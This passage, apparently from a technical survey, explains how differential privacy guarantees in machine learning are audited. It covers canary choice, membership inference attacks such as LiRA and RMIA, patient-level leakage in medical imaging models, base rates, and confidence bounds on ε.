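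The dataset attack almost reaches the proven ε, so the proof is nearly tight for the strongest attacker. A better proof could not lower ε much unless it assumed a weaker attacker or a different algorithm. For attackers with realistic access, the study did not establish whether the low bounds were due to low leakage or weak attacks. Later audits came much closer to the proven bound using only the final model. The dataset attack sets the learning rate to zero, so the model learns nothing and the attack tests the proof rather than a useful model.

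### Sequences of released models

Seeing the intermediate models added little in the third attack, but earlier versions can help a lot if the attacker knows when a record entered the data. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) explain this with a running average in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*. Suppose a service adds n records every month and publishes the average of all its data so far. After T months, one record makes up only 1/(nT) of the latest average. But an attacker who has the averages from just before and just after the record arrived can calculate the exact average of that month's records, where the record makes up 1/n. With ten records a month for ten months, and a target five standard deviations from the mean, having those two averages raises μ from 0.5 to about 1.6.

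The same idea works on neural networks. Michel and colleagues divide training into phases, release the model after each one, and put the canary into a single phase. The attacker compares the change in the weights over that phase with the canary's gradient. They tested this on a small classifier of clothing images trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8, using 1,900 rounds per audit. Only their attack's bound stayed above zero as the number of releases grew to ten. The bounds were smaller when the attacker saw only the canary's loss before and after the phase, or did not know which phase to examine.

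Real attackers may know which phase used a person's record from the date that person subscribed to a service. The method assumes that the record influences only one phase, so it isn't justified if the developer keeps training on the record or the attacker lacks the preceding version of the model. In Nasr and colleagues' experiment, the extra models may have helped so little because the record stayed in the data throughout and the attacker reduced the whole history to one average or maximum.

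### Auditing a stronger attacker than expected

An auditor who wants to check a proven guarantee should usually give the attacker all the access that the proof allows. A successful attack then refutes the claim, even if no real attacker would have that access. A failed attack is also more informative, because the best attack with more access is at least as good as the best attack with less. Testing with full access is also prudent because attacks improve and a developer cannot recall downloaded weights.

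However, such an audit can overstate the risk of a particular deployment. Modi and colleagues note that a developer can often enforce a weaker threat model by computing all gradients in-house and publishing no intermediate models. A bound from a gradient attack applies to an algorithm that outputs every update, and the true ε of an algorithm that outputs only the final model may be much lower. The developer needs a second audit, in which the attacker has realistic access, to estimate the risk of what they release.

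### One record or one person

A guarantee can protect a single record or everything that one person contributed, and the difference is large for people who contribute often. Under Gaussian differential privacy, a guarantee of μ = 0.5 per record allows μ = 3 for someone with six records. Dong and colleagues describe the first value as "reasonably private" and the second as "basically non-private". An audit must therefore add or remove all of a person's records together if the claim is about people, but change only one record if the claim is about records.

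Confusing a guarantee for one record with a measurement on a group can produce a false alarm. Modi and colleagues planted 500 gradient canaries together in a training method with a proven ε of 10 and measured a lower bound of 27.26. This does not contradict the proof, because the proof covers one record and the measurement describes all 500 together. They also warn that dividing the result by 500 would not give a valid bound for one record. The division fails because δ can grow exponentially with group size when a guarantee for one record is extended to many.

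### Adding, removing and replacing records

Guarantees for single records also depend on whether neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record (add/remove) or by one replaced record (replacement). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes a third convention, zero-out, which replaces a real record with a special empty one, so the dataset's size stays fixed even though one person's data is removed.

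Add/remove comparisons test whether someone's record was in the data at all. Replacement suits cases where everyone knows that a person took part, as in a census, and only their answers are secret.

A replacement amounts to one removal followed by one addition. Let D₀ be the dataset without the record in question, and let D and D′ contain two different versions of it. Applying an add/remove guarantee twice gives

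Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ E] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

So ε doubles, but δ also grows by a factor of 1 + e^ε, which is about 3,000 at ε = 8. *Beyond Membership* (2025) likewise notes that the usual factor of two between the two values of ε holds only if δ is rescaled.

At a fixed δ, the ε for replacing a record can be more than twice the ε for adding or removing one. Suppose one step of DP-SGD includes every record and uses σ = 1. Adding or removing a record shifts the gradient sum by at most C, so μ = 1. Replacing a record can shift the sum by 2C if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions, so μ = 2. At δ = 0.00001, ε is about 4.4 for add/remove and about 10 for replacement.

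An auditor who replaces a record but compares the result with an add/remove guarantee could therefore report a violation that does not exist. In *Beyond Membership*, the measured leakage sometimes exceeded the add/remove guarantee but stayed within the replacement guarantee. The opposite mistake makes an audit look weaker than it is, because adding one record can't produce all the leakage that a replacement guarantee allows.

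Wang and colleagues found a fault in implementations of DP-SGD whose divisor depends on the size of the dataset. An audit that uses the zero-out convention cannot detect this fault if the empty record still counts towards the size, because the divisor then stays the same.

### What makes a canary detectable

An attacker who sees every noisy update can score a canary by measuring how far the gradient sum extends in the direction of the canary's own gradient. For one step in which the canary takes part, the score is

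without the canary: B + Z

with the canary: a + B + Z

Here a is the length of the canary's gradient after clipping, which is at most C. Z is the privacy noise, with standard deviation σC, and B is what the other records' gradients add in the same direction. B varies because each batch is a random sample. If it varies with standard deviation s and roughly follows a bell curve, the attacker has to tell apart two bell curves with

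μ = a / √(σ²C² + s²).

Suppose C = 1 and σ = 1/3. A canary whose gradient has the full length, in a direction where no other record's gradient has a component, gives μ = 3. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker detects it 46% of the time. If the gradient is only a third as long, μ falls to 1 and the detection rate to 1.8%. A full-length gradient gives the same lower values if the other gradients vary in its direction with a standard deviation of 0.94. The privacy noise is identical in all three cases, so an audit with a poor canary can greatly underestimate how much a method leaks.

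This also explains why the last two attacks by Nasr and colleagues were the strongest. The gradient attack uses a gradient of the full length C and targets parameters that other records barely affect. The dataset attack almost entirely removes the other records' gradients.

A simpler gradient canary puts the full length C into a single parameter and zero everywhere else. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this design to audit a CIFAR-10 model. To check whether other records interfered, they compared the real scores of absent canaries with simulated scores that contained only privacy noise. The two matched except in the extreme tails, where there were few samples.

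A rough calculation suggests why. In a model with a million parameters, a gradient of length C typically has a size of about C/1,000 in each parameter. If the signs are random, a batch of 4,096 such gradients adds up to about 0.06C per parameter. The noise in Agrawal and colleagues' setup had a standard deviation of about 2.6C, roughly 40 times as large.

### Canaries made from ordinary inputs

A developer who computes gradients in-house receives only records, never planted gradients. To reflect this, an auditor has to plant an input and let the model produce the gradient. Modi and colleagues compared four kinds of input canary at a proven ε of 10. For each audit, they trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without, and the attacker saw only the final model. Where two experiments used the same kind of canary, the table gives both results.

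| Canary | Lower bound, CIFAR-10 | Lower bound, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Real image with a wrong label | 0.47, 0.73 | 2.45, 2.50 |
| Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Pattern along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 3.46 |
| Blank image | 0.46 | 2.45, 3.71 |

The third of these is the poisoned canary that Jagielski and colleagues introduced in 2020. It gave the highest bound on CIFAR-10. A blank image gave the highest bound on MNIST but one of the lowest on CIFAR-10. These figures rely on common statistical shortcuts that can inflate a bound, so they are more useful for comparing canaries than as strict limits. Results also varied between repeated experiments, so small gaps in the table probably mean little.

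An input can look very unusual and still be a poor canary. Modi and colleagues used a random record instead of a blank one on Purchase, a shopping dataset, because an all-zero input sends no signal through the type of network they trained on it. They also blended blank and mislabelled images in several proportions and found no clear relationship between the proportions and the bound.

The length of training also affects how well a canary works. *Beyond Membership* reports audits of a large image model with its final layer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Input canaries worked fairly well over 500 steps, but in runs of 2,500 steps they stopped working later in training. Sampling puts the canary in only some batches, and noise builds up in the steps between its appearances. The decline was greatest for specially designed inputs and adversarially chosen natural records.

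### Finding vulnerable natural records

An auditor can also test records already in the training data. This measures how much the model leaks about real people, but a random choice of records will usually miss the most exposed ones. The best membership inference attacks can find those records, but they often require training hundreds of extra models, each with as much compute as the original.

Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, found a way to identify vulnerable records with much less computation, using each record's loss over the course of training. The loss at the end of training is not very informative, because a low value can mean either that the record was easy to learn or that the model memorised it. The earlier losses help to separate these cases. The loss for a typical picture of a frog dropped within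 a few epochs (passes through the data) and stayed low. The loss for a frog of an unusual colour stayed fairly high until about epoch 70, then fell as the model memorised the image.

The LT-IQR (loss trace interquartile range) score measures how widely a record's loss varies during training. The developer saves each record's loss after every epoch, sorts these values, and subtracts the 25th percentile from the 75th. The range is narrow for records that the model learns early and wide for those it memorises late. Records that remain difficult to the end are less vulnerable than those that the model eventually fits (12% against 29% in a comparison of 100 records of each kind).

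To test the score, the team trained a CIFAR-10 model on 25,000 images. They counted a record as vulnerable if LiRA, a strong attack that here used 256 additional models, identified it at a false positive rate of 0.1%. About 10% of the records were vulnerable. Among the 250 records with the highest LT-IQR scores (the top 1%), 92% were vulnerable, which is the score's precision. Ranking by final loss or gradient length had a precision of only about 20%. On other models and datasets, the precision of LT-IQR ranged from 79% to 97%.

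Saving the losses made no measurable difference to training time. If the developer alters images at random during training and needs an extra pass to compute losses on the unaltered ones, each epoch takes about 20% longer. Other summaries of the losses, such as the mean, worked about as well as quartiles, so the useful information comes from the loss history itself.

The top 1% contained only 9% of the 2,435 vulnerable records, though a list of that size could have contained at most about 10% of them. Extending the list to the top 5% raised this share to 39% but lowered precision to 76%. LT-IQR also only ranks records and doesn't set a threshold above which a record counts as unsafe. It is therefore a good way to choose records for a full audit, but cannot replace one. Pollock and colleagues tested it on models trained without differential privacy, where memorisation is much stronger, so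 the same precision may not hold under DP-SGD.

### When planted canaries overstate the risk

An auditor testing a differential privacy guarantee can use any record as a canary, however extreme, because the guarantee covers every possible record. If a blank image leaks more than the proven ε allows, the guarantee is false, even if no customer would submit one.

An extreme canary can give a misleading estimate of the risk to real people. On MNIST, Nasr and colleagues' API attack could not detect a random digit, while their most powerful attacker nearly reached the proven bound. A gradient canary is especially unrealistic when the developer computes all the gradients, because there may be no record that could produce a similar gradient. It is a realistic threat in federated learning, where a malicious participant can send any update.

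Real people can still be much more exposed than the average suggests. Modi and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits so that three quarters of the images in each class had one colour and the rest had the other. A canary with the common colour gave a lower bound of 0.043, and one with the rare colour gave 1.145. Testing only a typical record would have missed the risk to the minority, and testing a weak canary can miss it too.

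An auditor can avoid both problems by testing the most exposed real records. Michel and colleagues took 1,000 candidates from the data and chose the one whose gradient was most unusual relative to how much gradients normally vary in each direction. LT-IQR can supply such candidates from a training run the developer has to do anyway. The resulting bound applies to someone who could actually be in the data, though a person with a more unusual record may join later.

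## Running the attack and scoring it record by record

After choosing the attacker's access and the records to test, the auditor needs a rule that turns a model's output into a guess about membership. The simplest rule, as in Nasr and colleagues' API attack, is to guess "member" if the model's loss on the record is low. Early attacks used the same loss threshold for every record, but Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) note in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that setting a separate threshold for each record works much better.

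Using one loss threshold for every record fails because a record may have a low loss only because it is easy to learn. The attacker tends to label a clear photograph of a ship as a member and an odd photograph as a non-member, whether or not the model was trained on them.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by measuring how models treat each record when it is in their training data and when it is not. Its likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, tests a record with a known correct label as follows.

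1. Train reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it. Most of their experiments used 256 models.
2. Note each model's confidence p, the probability it gives to the correct label.
3. Transform each confidence into φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while the transformed values roughly follow a bell curve.
4. Fit one Gaussian to the values from models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the rest, with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out.
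5. Query the target model and transform its confidence in the same way.
6. Divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. Answer "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the two means are 4 and 0 for an odd photograph and 6.5 and 6 for a clear one, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1. The target model gives the odd photograph a confidence of 97%, which transforms to 3.5. That value is about 370 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data. The model gives the clear photograph a confidence of 99.8%, which transforms to 6.2. The likelihood ratio there is 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way. An attacker who looked only at the loss would have judged the clear photograph more likely to have been in the training data.

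By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the exact likelihood ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate at any given false positive rate. LiRA approximates this test using only the model's confidence in one record and assumes normal distributions, so a stronger attack may exist.

Carlini and colleagues fitted curves to the distributions and matched an earlier attack that made no assumption about their shape, using 1/400 as many models. They also put each record in half of the training sets, so the same reference models could be used to test every record. One CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so 256 take about 26 hours on one machine. An offline version omits the models trained on the record and measures only how unusually high the target model's confidence is. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with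 the same number of models.

### An attack with one reference model

Training hundreds of reference models is impractical for large networks. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack called RMIA (robust membership inference attack) that can work with just one. The attacker first divides the target model's confidence in a record x by the average confidence of the reference models:

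r(x) = p_target(x) / p_reference(x).

The auditor divides the target model's confidence in a record x by the reference model's confidence to get r(x), then computes the same ratio for many other records z from the population. The score of x is the share of these records for which r(x) / r(z) is at least γ, a constant of 1 or more. For example, if the target's confidence in x is 97% and the reference model's is 50%, r(x) is 1.94. If γ is 1 and 495 of 500 comparison records have a lower ratio than x, x scores 0.99.

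LiRA needs a mean and a spread for each record, and estimating a spread takes more than one model. RMIA needs only one number per record from the reference models. It gets the spread by comparing the record with others, each of which requires a query rather than a training run. The comparison also cancels out differences that affect every record. For example, if the target model trained for longer and is more confident about everything, both r(x) and r(z) rise. When no reference model trained on x, the reference models' average confidence on x is too low to represent models both with and without the record, so RMIA applies a linear correction.

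Researchers often compare attacks by AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With one reference model on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Zarifzadeh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.872 for RMIA and 0.69 for LiRA. They find that RMIA outperforms LiRA at any computing budget. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) cite contrary evidence that LiRA finds a substantially larger number of vulnerable records at a false positive rate of 0.1% once the attacker has more than 128 reference models. An auditor who has trained that many can use them to run both attacks.

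In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used RMIA to attack two published models that read chest X-rays. They used a third published model as their only reference model, so they didn't need to train anything or use a graphics processor. The attack reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. In each test, the members came from one hospital's dataset and the non-members from another's. A model may be more confident about any image from the hospital whose images it was trained on, so the attack may have succeeded partly by detecting which hospital an image came from. Knolle and colleagues caution against comparing these figures with those from standard tests, but expect real attackers to face similar differences between datasets.

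### True positives at a low false positive rate

Researchers used to judge attacks mainly by accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues showed that this measure can be badly misleading. On a CIFAR-10 model, an attack with one loss threshold for all records was 60% accurate, but it could reliably identify only some non-members, and no members. All of the 1% of images with the highest losses were non-members. Of the 1% with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most confident of membership, only 48% were members.

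They therefore proposed reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The order of the attacks changes considerably under this measure. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Loss threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% |
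| Guesses about outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

AUC has the same weakness as accuracy because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including those above 50%, where an accusation of membership is worthless. Jebreel and colleagues ran an offline version of LiRA on a CIFAR-10 model they had trained to avoid overfitting. The AUC was 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Yet at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack caught 1.5% of members. Among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, it would flag about 148 members and 10 non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, it still caught 0.25% of members, about 250 times as many as guessing would.

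The choice of false positive rate matters too. Suppose an attack identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 0.5005. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate is about 0.2%, only twice the rate for guessing. At 0.001%, it is about 0.1%, a hundred times the rate for guessing. However, a test with 25,000 non-members cannot measure a false positive rate of 0.001%, because a single false positive is already a rate of 0.004%. The true positive rate reported at 0.001% is then the share of members that the attack identifies before its first false positive. Carlini and colleagues recommend also plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes.

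### What a pooled score averages over

A true positive rate at a low false positive rate is still an average over records. LiRA's true positive rate of 8.4% could mean that the attack identifies the same 8.4% of records in every model, which would be a serious risk for a few people, or that it identifies each record in 8.4% of models, which would be a modest risk for everyone.

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four versions of the membership game by what stays the same between rounds.

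| Fixed | The score averages over |
|---|---|
| nothing | records, datasets and the randomness of training |
| the trained model | records |
| the record | the other records and the randomness of training |
| the record and the rest of the dataset | the randomness of training |

An audit of a differential privacy guarantee normally uses the last version, with a worst-case record and dataset. Ye and colleagues warn that success rates from different versions measure different kinds of leakage, even if the attacks look alike.

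Jebreel and colleagues found that at extremely low false positive rates, the list of people an attack flags changes a lot from one training run to the next, so one attack doesn't reliably identify the exposed people. The ranking of records by likelihood ratio is more stable. To measure one record's risk, the auditor has to repeat the game for that record over many models.

### Holding the dataset fixed

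Most such tests draw a new set of other records for each model. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, argue that this misestimates a record's risk for a developer about to release a model trained on one particular dataset. A 70-year-old student may be unique in one sample of 1,000 people but have several people much like her in another, so her risk depends on which sample the developer used.

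Guépin and colleagues scored the same records in two ways. In the averaged set-up, they trained each model on a fresh sample from a larger pool, and half of the samples included the target record. In the fixed set-up, they trained half the models on the actual dataset and half on that dataset with the target replaced by another record. Apart from the choice of replacement, these models differed only in their random starting points. They counted a record as high-risk if the attack's AUC on it exceeded 0.8.

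The averaged set-up missed 94% of the high-risk records for Synthpop, a program that generates artificial data resembling a real table. This test used 1,000 people from the Adult census data and 1,000 models for each set-up, and the miss rate was the same on UK census data. For Baynet, another generator, the averaged set-up missed 73% and 67% on the two datasets. For a CIFAR-10 classifier attacked with LiRA, it missed 40%.

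These percentages make the two set-ups look further apart than they are, because a record that scores 0.81 in one and 0.79 in the other counts as missed. For Synthpop on the Adult data, the typical difference in AUC was 0.07. It exceeded 0.1 for 15% of records and reached 0.26 for one. The differences are mostly real, since sampling error with 1,000 models was only about 0.01. Guépin and colleagues present evidence that the averaged score is the mean of a record's scores across datasets. If so, it must overstate the risk in some datasets, and the miss rate does not count those errors.

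Averaging also understates how much an attacker gains from knowing the rest of the data. This knowledge raised the mean AUC against Synthpop from 0.601 to 0.792 with the dataset fixed, but only from 0.600 to 0.636 in the averaged set-up. Differential privacy is meant to protect against an attacker with this knowledge.

Auditing with a fixed dataset takes more computation, because each target record needs its own set of models trained without that record. When the auditor resamples the data, one batch of models can score every record, since each record is in some training sets and absent from others. Using a fixed dataset took about 1.2 hours of processor time per record for Synthpop, but the computation could be prohibitive for a large network. Guépin and colleagues suspect that the gap between the set-ups narrows in larger datasets, where an outlier in one sample is more likely to be an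 outlier in the next, but they did not test this fully.

### Patient-level scores in medical models

Knolle and colleagues scored individual records in seven clinical datasets, most of which hold several records for some patients.

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED | mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
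| FairVision | images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | photographs of skin conditions | 16,523 | unknown |
| PTB-XL | electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

For each dataset, the team trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients. All of a patient's records were included or left out together. In early trials, the team had split the data by record instead, which made patients with several similar records look safer than they were.

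Each record then had about 100 confidence values from models that trained on it and 100 from models that did not. After the same transformation as in LiRA, the record's AUC follows from the two means and variances:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)).

A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the data. An attacker who combined the evidence from several records might do better. Because the other patients change from model to model, Guépin and colleagues' argument implies that these scores may understate some patients' risk in the dataset a hospital actually uses.

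When Knolle and colleagues pooled all the records in the usual way, the attack looked barely better than guessing on every dataset. The scores for individual patients showed a small group at high risk in each dataset, and the attack was nearly perfect on some of these patients. They add that pooled results hide these patients even at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

The attacker did not always need the complete record. The team kept only age, sex, main complaints and vital signs from the emergency department data, and only one of the twelve leads from the electrocardiograms. This generally weakened the attack, but some patients still had high scores.

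An AUC close to 1 for one record is more alarming than the same value for a whole dataset, but the attack can still make errors. If the two bell curves have equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a true positive rate of about 22% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and an AUC of 0.99 corresponds to about 58%.

The number of exposed patients grew sharply in larger models. On the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues counted those with an AUC of at least 0.95:

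| Model | Share with an AUC of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | 0 |
| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64-pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, 128-pixel images | 1 in 10 |

This dataset does not identify patients, so the team treated every photograph as a different person. One in 10,000 people is therefore only one or two photographs, and one in 10 is about 1,650. The two transformers have the same architecture and differ in image size, so a bigger network cannot explain the hundredfold rise between them. More detailed images may be easier to memorise. The team also kept the training settings they had tuned for the small network, and better settings might have reduced the leakage.

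The larger models were considerably better at diagnosing skin conditions. Knolle and colleagues connect this to a theory that a model must fit rare cases in its training data to do well on rare cases it has not seen. If so, an accurate model must expose some of its training data. On CheXpert, exposure also grew with model size, but by less. The transformers were worse at diagnosis than the residual networks on that dataset, so choosing the smaller model would have improved both privacy and accuracy.

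### Sampling error in the highest scores

Taking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. If a patient has 18 mammograms and the attack does no better than chance on any of them, some will still score above 0.5 by luck, and the maximum will be one of those scores.

Knolle and colleagues report small standard errors for all records. With 100 models on each side, the standard formula gives an AUC standard error of about 0.041 when the true value is 0.5 and about 0.016 when it is 0.95. These errors apply to one record's score, not to the maximum over a patient's records. The maximum of 18 independent scores at chance level would average about 0.57. EMBED has between 18 and 19 mammograms per patient, so this inflation could noticeably shift the lower part of its curve. The actual inflation is smaller because similar images from one patient tend to have similar errors.

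Noise of this size cannot turn unexposed patients into near-perfect targets. An AUC of 0.95 is 11 standard errors above chance, and even the highest of 360,000 chance-level scores would typically be only about 0.69. But noise can affect how many patients pass 0.95. A record with a true AUC of 0.90 has about a 1% chance of scoring above 0.95, while a patient with 18 such records has about a 20% chance that at least one will, if the errors are independent. The most striking figure, 1 in 10 for the skin photographs, does not involve a maximum over records.

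An auditor could avoid the inflation by using half the models to pick each patient's most exposed record and the other half to score it.

### Differential privacy and patients with several records

Knolle and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy on the electrocardiograms and mammograms. Smaller values of ε lowered the attack's success for all patients. The privacy guarantee covered single records. In most settings, no patient's score exceeded the highest AUC that this guarantee allows, but some patients' scores did at ε = 1.

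The researchers expected this because the guarantee covers each record rather than everything a patient contributed. Under a Gaussian differential privacy approximation, ε = 1 at their values of δ corresponds to a μ between 0.25 and 0.3, which limits the AUC for one record to about 0.57 or 0.58. For 18 records together, μ could reach 4.5, which allows an AUC above 0.99. They conclude that fully protecting every patient requires a guarantee for patients rather than records.

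That conclusion follows from the mathematics, but these scores are weak evidence for it. The limit at ε = 1 is only about two standard errors above chance. Even without leakage, about 3–4% of records would exceed it by luck, and about half of patients with 18 independent scores would have at least one score above it. To show that multiple records caused the excess, the researchers would have to correct for taking each patient's highest score, or compare patients with one record against patients with many.

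### Groups with more exposed records

Knolle and colleagues compared the make-up of the 1% of records with the highest AUC in a dataset with that of the whole dataset to find out who faces the greatest risk. In the emergency department data, records of Black patients were 31% more common in this top 1% than overall. Records of patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common, and those of patients with cancer were 18% more common.

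The differences were larger in the mammograms. Findings suspicious of cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset, and extremely dense breasts more than 8 times as often. The models were trained to predict only breast density and were not given the tumour findings. A record can therefore be exposed because of a feature that the model was not trained to predict.

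Rarity seems to partly explain the excess risk, since most of the large excesses were in groups that made up less than 20% of a dataset. But the correlation between group size and excess risk was only weak to moderate, so other differences probably matter too. In the mammograms, for instance, differences in breast density probably account for some of the apparent differences by race.

This analysis counts records rather than patients. The statistical test treats each record as independent, but a woman with 20 similar mammograms can appear 20 times among the most exposed records, so the analysis probably overstates the significance of its results, especially for EMBED. Counting each patient once would give a fairer test.

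### Base rates and narrow cohorts

These tests usually include equal numbers of members and non-members, whereas a real attacker often faces a population in which few people are members. Jebreel and colleagues argue that balanced tests therefore exaggerate how much an attacker can conclude. What matters to the attacker is precision, the share of flagged people who really are members. If a fraction π of the candidates are members,

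precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies this formula at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The middle column uses the 2.7% true positive rate that Jebreel and colleagues measured for LiRA on their carefully trained CIFAR-10 model. The last column uses the 58% that corresponds to a single record with an AUC of 0.99.

| Share of candidates who are members | Precision, all records pooled | Precision, highly exposed record |
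|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 75% | 98% |
| 1% | 22% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 37% |

A real attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing the target's training data. Jebreel and colleagues used reference models to set it, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. On the same CIFAR-10 model, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely. Mean precision was 91% when a tenth of the candidates were members and 67% when only 1% were. They suggest that this uncertainty gives people plausible deniability.

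They also found that common training practices weaken the attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, measures against overfitting cut LiRA's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a model pretrained on other images cut it to 0.5% and raised the model's accuracy from 93.6% to 97%. These figures pool all records, so a few records could remain highly exposed. That may be why Knolle and colleagues found that better models of skin conditions exposed more patients, even though they also took steps to prevent overfitting.

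The base rate, the share of candidates that are members, affects what an attacker can conclude about a person but not how much the model leaks. Differential privacy limits the true positive rate at each false positive rate, and neither rate depends on the base rate. An audit of a privacy guarantee can therefore test equal numbers of members and non-members without overstating the leakage.

The risk to actual people depends largely on what membership reveals. Knolle and colleagues accept that learning someone's membership may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population, but not if it was trained only on cancer patients.

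A narrow cohort like this is a tiny share of the general population, so the base-rate objection still applies to an attacker who tests people at random. But an attacker often knows more about a particular target. Suppose an employer knows that someone attended a clinic where one patient in ten joined the cohort. By the table's figures, a positive result raises the probability that this person has cancer from 10% to 75%, or to 98% if their record is highly exposed. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that even moderate precision can help an attacker choose whom to investigate further. At a base rate of 1%, an insurer might turn an applicant away even though a pooled precision of 22% is too low to prove anything about their health.

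## Turning attack results into a lower bound on ε

An attack's error rates are estimated from a limited number of training runs, so the auditor has to allow for chance before calculating ε. Auditors usually replace each measured error rate with the highest rate still plausible given the data, and calculate ε from those.

### The many-run procedure

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) calls the standard procedure "classic auditing". It works as follows.

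1. Choose a dataset, a canary and an attack that gives each trained model a score.
2. Train some models with the canary and some without it, changing only the random seed. Use their scores to fix a threshold, then discard these models.
3. Train n new models with the canary and n without it. Answer "member" for each model whose score exceeds the threshold.
4. Count the false negatives among the first group and the false positives among the second.
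5. Compute an upper confidence limit for each error rate, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is based on the exact binomial distribution.
6. Solve the testing inequality and its mirror image for ε, and keep the larger result.

If ᾱ is the upper limit on the false positive rate and β̄ the upper limit on the false negative rate, the last step gives

ε ≥ max{log((1 − β̄ − δ)/ᾱ), log((1 − ᾱ − δ)/β̄), 0}.

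The first term is calculated from the attack's "member" answers and the second from its "non-member" answers, and either can be larger. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives an example of an attack with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%. If δ = 0 and we ignore sampling error, the first term is log(0.8/0.4) = log 2 and the second is log(0.6/0.2) = log 3. Using the larger term needs no extra statistical correction, because both terms rely on the same two confidence limits. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, the chance that either fails is at most 5%, so the bound on ε holds with 95% confidence.

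For some pair of neighbouring datasets, the bound approaches the true ε as the number of runs grows. The auditor doesn't know which pair, and extra runs cannot make up for a poor canary or a weak attack.

### What 1,000 models can show

Suppose an auditor trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without it. The attack detects the canary in 250 of the first 500 models and raises no false alarms in the others. The auditor sets δ = 0.00001 and uses 97.5% confidence for each rate.

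The measured false positive rate is zero, which would make ε infinite. But if the true rate were p, the attack would still have a (1 − p)^500 chance of raising no false alarms. That chance falls to 2.5% at p = 0.74%, which is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit. The same method puts the false negative rate at no more than 54.5%, so the true positive rate is at least 45.5%. The bound is

ε ≥ log((0.455 − 0.00001)/0.0074) ≈ 4.1.

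The other direction gives only 0.6.

A perfect attack would detect the canary in all 500 models, and both error rates would have an upper limit of 0.74%. The lower bound on ε would be log(0.9926/0.0074), or about 4.9. No attack can give a higher bound with 1,000 models, even if the algorithm outputs all its training data.

This ceiling is roughly log(n/3.7), so it rises slowly, from 5.6 with 1,000 models on each side to 7.9 with 10,000. Certifying an ε of 8 would take about 11,000 models on each side and an attack that never made a mistake.

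Small counts also weaken the bound. Modi and colleagues consider an attack with 11 detections and one false alarm. The ratio of 11 gives an ε estimate of 2.4, but the Clopper–Pearson limits reduce the bound to zero. The bound is zero whether the counts come from 1,000 runs or 10,000, so an attack that rarely succeeds must be run enough times to produce many detections.

### The first audits of DP-SGD

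Jagielski and colleagues were the first to audit DP-SGD in this way. They began with a known poisoning attack, which adds a white square to the corner of some training images and changes their labels. Such attacks rely on large gradients, which clipping shrinks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the attack gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, even when training used clipping but no noise.

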